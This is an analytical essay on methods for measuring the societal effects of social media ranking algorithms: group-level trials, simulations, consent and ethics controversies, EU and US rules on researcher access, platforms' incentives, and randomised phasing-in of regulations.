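Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that a method's name doesn't make its results causal and that every method relies on assumptions, but some methods need stronger assumptions than others. A well-run experiment on individuals gives a credible estimate of the effect of changing one person's feed, though a critic may want to know about a different effect. Researchers using observational data usually have to defend even that estimate against confounding.

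### Assigning whole communities

Economists who study experiments have long tried to handle interference through experimental design. Imbens (2024), in *Interference and Complex Experiments*, lists several designs for estimating the global treatment effect. One is to assign everyone in a group to the same condition, as platforms already do when they test features that friends use together.

Researchers have begun to use this approach for social questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment on political discussion that used Reddit's division into separate forums, and another that worked with whole municipalities in Mexico to study how political information in Facebook adverts affects elections. They also cite an ongoing trial led from the University of Cambridge that uses a group-level design to study social media and teenagers' mental health. The design suits teenagers because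 restricting one pupil's use may leave her out of her friends' conversations, while restricting a whole group's use also changes what her friends do.

A hypothetical school trial shows the trade-off. Suppose restricting one pupil's use improves her well-being by 0.1 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule, detecting this takes 1,600 pupils in each half of the trial. If researchers instead assign whole year groups of 150, and the correlation between pupils in the same year group is 0.02, they need about four times as many pupils to detect an effect of the same size. But if restricting everyone doubles the effect to 0.2, the requirement falls back to about 1,600. Assigning year groups then takes no more pupils than assigning individuals, and it measures the effect of restricting everyone, which a school or government is more likely to ask about.

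Groups are still only parts of a society. Pupils have friends at other schools, and people in a Mexican municipality watch national television. No trial can randomly assign which of hundreds of separate copies of the United States have social media. Group-level trials also can't recreate the years before their participants joined, so they help more with the problem of dilution than with hysteresis.

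### Simulating a national debate

Where no experiment is possible, researchers can build a model and change its rules. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They studied how several thousand very active users retweeted posts by 75 to 90 "leaders", meaning news outlets and political accounts. The model predicts the number of times a user will retweet a leader in a month by multiplying three quantities:

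expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of them from that leader × chance of retweeting each one

If a user sees 200 posts, a tenth of them from one leader, such as a newspaper, and she retweets 5% of those, the model predicts one retweet. A change in ranking alters the share of posts she sees from each leader, whereas a campaign to make people more careful alters her chance of retweeting them. The model estimates the number of posts she sees and each leader's share from her past activity, the leaders' posting and the habits of similar users. It estimates her chance of retweeting from how often she retweeted each leader the month before. Pisani and colleagues fitted six parameters that control how much these influences count.

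In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model described users' retweets better than repeating the previous month did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's first lockdown began. This is a fairly weak test, because the researchers tuned the model's six parameters to the same month it described. The model's simulated segregation, a measure of how far leaders' audiences form separate groups, had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual figures.

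Pisani and colleagues then simulated a chronological feed. Segregation fell in every simulation, by an average of 0.11 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When only a random 10% of users had the chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations. The average user spread retweets across the equivalent of about one more leader, and made 1.5 fewer retweets a month. Segregation stayed almost unchanged when they simulated two interventions against misinformation, one that teaches people to spot manipulation and one that prompts them to think about accuracy.

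Part of the result follows from how the researchers represented the feed. In the simulation, users see posts only from leaders they retweeted the previous month, and each leader's share of the feed depends only on how often that leader posts. The algorithm no longer favours leaders popular with similar users, so attention tends to spread out. A real chronological feed also includes accounts that a user follows but hasn't recently retweeted. The simulation also assumes that people see as many posts as before, but people with a chronological feed in the Meta experiment spent less time on Facebook, so the simulation may understate the loss of engagement.

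In the model, leaders' posts also stay fixed, users and leaders form no new connections, and effects don't pass from one user to another or from one month to the next. The model can show how separate changes in attention add up to a different pattern across the network, but it leaves out the feedback, social influence and adaptation by creators that Bak-Coleman and colleagues think experiments miss. Less segregated audiences don't necessarily feel warmer towards their opponents, so the result doesn't contradict experiments that found no change in affective polarization.

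### When different methods agree

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining observational studies, experiments and models, as researchers do in climate science and public health. Observational data can reveal a worrying pattern, an experiment can test a mechanism that might explain it, and a model can show whether that mechanism is strong enough to affect society. If methods with different assumptions give the same result, that result is less likely to come from one false assumption.

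Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, but if the errors have the same cause, both could be wrong 20% of the time. An experiment on readers and a simulation with fixed posts could both wrongly find that a new ranking does little harm, because neither lets creators adapt to it.

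A model also can't independently confirm a result that the researchers built into it. Pisani and colleagues used effects found in earlier experiments to set the strength of their two interventions against misinformation, so the model can estimate what those effects would do across a network but can't verify them. The work on community notes provides a better test, because the model made a prediction about the whole platform that a separate observational study could have contradicted.

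Methods can also agree on the direction of an effect but not its size. The Italian simulation and the Meta experiments both found that a chronological feed reduces engagement, but the simulation counted retweets and the experiments measured time spent. A government weighing the drawbacks of a new rule would still need to know how large the reduction would be among the people the rule covers.

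## Consent, law, access and incentives

A government could estimate a recommender system's effects from a randomised test on the platform itself. Large platforms already have the software to run one. The main obstacles are that users may object, the law rarely lets outsiders require a test, and a company has little to gain from proving that its own product does harm.

### Testing people without asking them

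Platforms test most changes without asking users, relying on a general permission in their terms of service. The practice became notorious in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether moods spread between friends. Each time a feed loaded, the software left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words for one group, and some that contained negative words for another. Each user's chance of missing any given emotional post was between 10% and 90%. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

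People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect that small takes 40,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000. The study only counted words, so it can't show how anyone felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may just think it's a bad time to share good news.

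The effect was tiny, but many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without telling them. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but the university's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. American rules on research with human subjects did not bind Facebook, a private company. *PNAS*, the journal that published the study, later issued an expression of concern that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

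Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, suggest that researchers may have moved towards explicitly asking participants for consent. They contrast two studies. One reanalysed a long-running test of Twitter's recommender. Twitter's terms covered the test because its purpose was to improve the algorithm. The other was the 2020 experiment with a chronological feed on Facebook, whose purpose fell outside Facebook's terms and whose participants all agreed to take part. Explicit consent has a scientific drawback, since only 1.3% of the people who saw Facebook's invitation accepted it.

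Researchers outside a platform can also experiment on people without consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. To tailor some comments, the team had a language model guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only afterwards.

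In a draft paper, the team reported that its comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. That comparison wasn't randomised, because human commenters choose which posts to answer. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

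The Zurich experiment is harder to defend than Facebook's because the Zurich team deceived people about whom they were talking to, in a place where they had gone to talk to other people. Facebook changed which real posts people saw, on a service that always selects posts.

### Objecting to the comparison itself

Some people dislike experiments even when lack of consent can't be the reason. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when inserting a catheter. Some participants read that he would print the steps on doctors' badges, and others that he would hang up a poster. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. The experiment drew more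 objections than either policy, although the director didn't ask patients for permission in any version.

More people can object to an experiment than to either policy it tests, even if nobody dislikes experiments themselves. If 30 people in a hundred object only to badges and another 30 only to posters, an experiment that uses both gives 60 people something to object to. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found in *Critical Condition* that people disliked corporate experiments no more than the worst policy in them. But when Heck and colleagues (2020) asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, many rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Objections to experiments probably come partly from dislike of a policy and partly from dislike of experimenting.

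Meyer, a bioethicist, has called it an illusion that an experiment is riskier than imposing one of its conditions on everyone. A company that launches an untested change also acts on people without their consent. If the change is harmful, a test on 1% of a service's 100 million users exposes one million people to it, while a launch exposes all 100 million, and without a control group the company may never discover the harm.

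This is a good defence of testing changes that a company would otherwise launch untested, but it doesn't cover treatments that exist only for research. Facebook apparently had no plan to launch a feed that hid friends' happy posts, so its experiment wasn't an alternative to a wider launch. The argument also doesn't excuse the deception on Reddit. A reasonable rule might let platforms test ordinary product changes under a clear general notice with a way to opt out, but require explicit consent when a study adds a risk that users wouldn't otherwise face.

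### What European law lets researchers request

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the clearest legal rights. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of its population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. Companies in the group must assess and act to reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health.

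Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, regulators can make a company explain the design and testing of its recommender. Researchers independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public on the platform. "Vetted" researchers, who must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge, can apply for non-public data.

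The procedure for vetted researchers has been open since 29 October 2025 (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). A researcher applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) adds that a platform that objects must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

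Researchers can use this procedure to ask for the results of past experiments. The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), includes the results of A/B tests on new features among its examples of data that researchers can request. These examples appear in the preamble, which guides how authorities interpret the binding articles but creates no separate right. According to the preamble, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but are not an automatic ground for refusal. A commentator in Tech Policy Press welcomed the mention of A/B tests in the draft and predicted that platforms would resist on grounds of privacy or intellectual property.

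A more basic difficulty is that researchers may not know what data to ask for. They must show that the data are necessary and proportionate to their project, but Thorburn and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which experiments a platform has run. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that this test should be read broadly, because a narrow reading would require researchers to describe in advance what they're trying to discover. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues needn't be complete.

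Researchers could get round this by first requesting a list of tests. A researcher studying teenagers could ask for the date, treatment and metrics of every ranking test that included them in a given year, then request full results for the relevant ones. A complete list also matters because researchers who saw only the tests a platform thought worth mentioning would mostly see effects that chance had exaggerated.

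### Why access to data is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a less personalised feed would make 16-year-olds less anxious. If the platform has never tested such a feed, there is no result to request. Article 40 covers data that a platform holds, and under the delegated act a platform may decline a request because the data do not exist. The researcher can get engagement logs, but these have the problems of confounding and missing outcomes that made an experiment necessary.

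In May 2024, while the Commission was still drafting the delegated act, Knott and colleagues urged it to close this gap by letting vetted researchers run their own A/B tests on platforms. The Commission instead adopted rules on sharing data, as Thorburn and colleagues had expected from the wording of Article 40.

Article 37 may offer another route. It requires an independent audit of each large platform every year. The audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let auditors test algorithmic systems if they still have reasonable doubts after examining the platform's own controls, or if they consider a test necessary. Knott and colleagues note that the rules define tests to include "experiments". It is less certain that this covers a randomised trial on real users, because the word could also mean feeding sample posts into a classifier.

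Even on the generous reading, a trial would have to help an auditor check whether the platform has complied with the Act, because that is the auditor's job. Under the same rules, auditors are to compare how a platform dealt with risks before and after it introduced a safety measure. An auditor making this comparison can easily mistake the effect of a seasonal change or a news event for the effect of the measure.

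In *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) makes a related criticism. A log may record that someone watched a series of body-image videos at 11 p.m., but it can't show whether the videos upset her. Stravato Emes proposes asking people to report their feelings briefly and often, then matching their answers to what they saw. These reports would measure the missing outcome, but confounding would remain, because a person who already feels bad about her body may seek out such videos. Randomly assigning feeds while collecting these reports would deal with both problems.

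Regulators have so far concentrated on access to public data, which is simpler than access to experiments. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out. The preliminary findings against X concerned public data, as did those against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. These cases show that the Commission will enforce Article 40, but they don't test whether a platform has to hand over its experiments.

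### American proposals and free speech

In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have made platforms cooperate with research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Thorburn and colleagues point out that the draft didn't mention experiments. The bill had stalled in the Senate by June 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

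Minnesota passed a narrower law in 2024, the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, effective 1 July 2025. It requires platforms to disclose the results of experiments they have run. Like Article 40, it doesn't let outsiders start new ones.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a serious obstacle to any law that would force platforms to run ranking experiments. Thorburn and colleagues warn that forcing a platform to reorder posts, even for a temporary experiment designed by academics, could violate its right to decide what it publishes. Users' consent wouldn't solve this, because the right belongs to the platform.

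A month after they wrote, the Supreme Court strengthened this objection in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but left open whether feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior are protected too. Courts might therefore uphold an order to alter a purely engagement-based ranking. Disclosure laws are less intrusive but also open to challenge. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content.

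Thorburn and colleagues suggest that ordinary lawsuits could also give platforms some incentive to run experiments. If a platform promises users that it won't cause some harm and they sue it for breaking the promise, an experiment may be its best defence. The platform has this incentive only if it expects a favourable result.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

A test can show that a safer design would cost money. Project Daisy, for example, hid the number of likes on Instagram and Facebook posts. In one Instagram test that Knott and colleagues cite, it produced a 2% reduction in a measure of how often people compared themselves unfavourably with others. The Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reports that it also reduced advertising, revenue and engagement metrics in tests. In 2021 Meta made hiding likes an option instead of the default.

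A similar choice came up in an August 2026 trial in Oakland, California. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told the jury Meta had rejected a proposal to switch on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core metrics. Only 0.2% of teenagers used the optional version, so comparing users with non-users would show little about what the default would do.

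Research that finds harm can also be used as evidence in court. According to filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta found a causal link between its products and worse mental health, then stopped the research. The filings allege that in the study, which began in 2020 under the name Project Mercury, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

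Meta replies that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to its spokesman, Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, the study was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and they could not. People know when they have quit Facebook, so those who have heard that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

In almost every experiment on quitting social media, participants know which treatment they received, which is a real weakness. In the 2020 election study, both groups quit for a time, but the people who stayed away longer knew they were doing so. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) found small improvements in that group's emotional state, including one of 0.041 standard deviations for those who left Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under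 25 for the Instagram effect.

Meta therefore helped to publish one experiment with this flaw and stopped another, so the flaw is a weak reason for keeping the pilot's results private, though it may have been a good reason not to pay for a larger, similar study. The published results make the direction of the alleged finding plausible but can't confirm its size. The plaintiffs chose the documents in the court filings, so a fair judgement would need the full protocol and data. A platform could avoid most expectation effects by changing the ranking instead of asking people to quit, since users often don't notice a new ranking.

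Accounts of Meta's internal rules also conflict. In written answers to a Senate committee, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said that lawyers reviewed every stage of research on sensitive subjects such as harm to children. Meta denies that lawyers could approve or reject projects and says they never edit results. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly unredacted documents that reportedly show the company rebuffing its own staff's efforts to study teenagers' health. But a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that an earlier leak had shown how easily people misrepresent user research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

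### When disclosure discourages testing

Forcing companies to publish their experiments could make this problem worse. Thorburn and colleagues warn that companies might stop measuring their effects on society if they knew the results would become public.

A law that requires companies to publish test results could leave everyone knowing less, including the companies. To use invented numbers, suppose a test would help a company make better decisions worth $1 million. The test has a 20% chance of revealing harm, and that result would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits if it became public. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance of a leak, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $10 million, or $600,000, so it runs the test. If the law requires publication, the expected cost rises to $2 million and the company doesn't run it.

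A penalty of more than $1 million for failing to test would make the test worthwhile again. Regulators could apply such a penalty to major ranking changes and specify a few outcomes that every test has to measure, such as sleep or distress. But the company would still design the test and could choose a sample too small to detect harm, so regulators would also need to set a minimum statistical power. Thorburn and colleagues prefer to give outsiders some ability to initiate experiments, so that an experiment can go ahead even if the company fears the results.

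### What an experiment costs

For a large platform, the direct cost of one more test is usually small. Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 100 million users get a chronological feed for three months and spend a fifth less time there, as people did in the 2020 Facebook experiment. Total time on the platform would fall by 0.004%, whereas launching the feed for everyone would reduce it by 20%. A company therefore has more reason to worry about the revenue it could lose by acting on the result than about the revenue it would lose during the test.

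Some treatments take more engineering work than others. Switching off an existing part of the ranking is easy, but a new kind of ranking needs new code, which engineers must maintain as the rest of the product changes. This was one reason the Meta study tested only simple changes to the feed. Outside experiments also use traffic that product teams want, and Knott and colleagues accept that regulators would have to limit how many are run.

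Thorburn and colleagues are less worried about privacy and trade secrets. An A/B test can measure an algorithm's effects without revealing its code, and researchers usually need only averages across large groups. That is true of simple outcomes such as viewing time, but a study of political attitudes needs survey answers linked to each person's feed, which is much more sensitive. Averages for a very small subgroup can also reveal something about its members. They suggest letting researchers send their analyses to the platform's servers without seeing the raw data, or adding a calculated amount of random noise to the results.

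Without a platform's cooperation, researchers depend on workarounds such as browser extensions, and their other sources of data have become scarcer. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Who should choose, pay and run

Proposals for outside experiments differ mainly in how they divide control. The table compares two of them with the Meta study and with audits under European law.

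| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2020 election study | Academics proposed them, but Meta could refuse | Meta, though it didn't pay the academics | Mostly Meta's staff, with academics checking the code |
| Audit under Article 37 | The auditor, for questions of compliance | The platform | The auditor, with the platform's help |
| Thorburn and colleagues | A scientific body, after an ethics review | Research funders, platforms or both | Outside researchers with platform staff |
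| Knott and colleagues | A review panel, like those that award research grants | Left open | Outside researchers, using the platform's testing tools |

The choice of tests matters most. Research has only "independence by permission" when a company can refuse to let a question be studied, even if researchers are free to publish the answer. Letting a scientific body choose the tests would remove that veto. The body would have its own biases, since grant panels can favour fashionable subjects and established universities, but it would have no financial reason to avoid a particular result. The platform would still need a right to object that a test was unsafe or technically impossible, and someone else should rule on the objection.

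Funding is easier to arrange. Researchers paid directly by a platform may hope for more work from it, and readers may suspect that they do. If all large platforms pay into a fund that a public body distributes, no company can reward researchers for findings it likes. Public money alone would also work, but taxpayers would be paying to check private products.

Platform staff will probably have to do much of the work whatever the law says, because nobody else knows the systems well enough. Undisclosed ranking changes, which damaged the Meta study, would therefore remain a problem. The delegated act partly addresses this by listing changelogs, which record changes to a system, among the data researchers can request. A law on experiments could require platforms to supply changelogs automatically for the whole test period.

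Knott and colleagues borrow their safeguards from medical trials, where researchers register plans in advance, declare conflicts of interest and publish the results. They would also have researchers test each change first in a simulation, then on the company's own evaluators, and only then on users who had consented. The comparison with medicine is useful but imperfect, because a new drug has to pass a trial before it goes on sale, whereas a platform can launch a new ranking without one. Strict rules for outside researchers would not affect the far larger number of changes that companies make without outside review.

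Voluntary schemes have proved fragile. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same group's attempts to use companies' own test methods to study whether recommenders lead people towards violent extremism. The American and New Zealand governments agreed to a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft, but news of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter came as the report was going to press. The group also found that companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to such discussions, and it recommended including the engineers who run the tests.

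### Phasing in a legal requirement at random

Governments can also run experiments without a new research system. When they order platforms to change something, they can have the change start at different times for different people, in random order. Those still waiting serve as a control group.

Mexico randomised the rollout of its anti-poverty programme Progresa. In 1998 it began paying families in 320 randomly chosen villages, while 186 others had to wait until about the end of 1999. The government meant to pay everyone eventually but couldn't reach all the villages at once, so some would have had to wait anyway. Choosing them by lottery gave researchers credible estimates of the programme's effects.

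Australia now has a similar opportunity. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that the Australian government is moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so users would get a chronological feed unless they chose otherwise. Meta and other companies say that engagement always falls on chronological feeds. Hutchinson asks whether lower engagement would be a bad thing, and introducing the change in phases could help answer that question.

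Suppose the government divided the country into 40 regions and switched the default in 20 of them six months early. If average time on social media varied between regions by 3% after adjusting for earlier use, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 × 3% × √(2/20), or about 2.7%, so it would easily detect a fall of a fifth. For warmth towards political opponents, regional averages might vary by 0.05 standard deviations, which would make the smallest detectable effect about 0.044. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of only 0.027, so a null result would not rule out a small improvement.

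Assigning defaults by region has two advantages over assigning them to individual users. Most people's close friends would have the same default, so the comparison would include much of the effect that friends have on one another. Researchers would also only need to know where someone lived to tell which group they were in, so they could measure sleep or well-being with ordinary surveys, without asking the platform for anything. However, assigning individuals would give much more precise results.

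The test would measure the effect of changing the default, which differs from the effect of using a chronological feed because some people would switch back. Researchers could correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the share of people who kept the new default, as in the Twitter comparisons. They should not compare the people who kept the new feed with those who rejected it. That comparison reversed the sign of most effects at Twitter.

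The same method could apply to the safety measures for teenagers that Meta agreed to in August 2026, subject to court approval. They include default time limits and restrictions on late-night use in the United States. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. If they start everywhere on the same day, researchers will have only before-and-after comparisons, in a year when schools and governments are also changing their rules on social media.

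A lottery means that some children get a protection later than others. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the measure works, or when companies need several months to introduce it anyway. It would be wrong to delay a measure against a proven and serious danger just to study it. A platform might try to influence the result by making the chronological feed worse during the test, so regulators would need a record of every change to both feeds. Research on attitudes to experiments suggests that some parents would object to the lottery even if they would have accepted either starting date.
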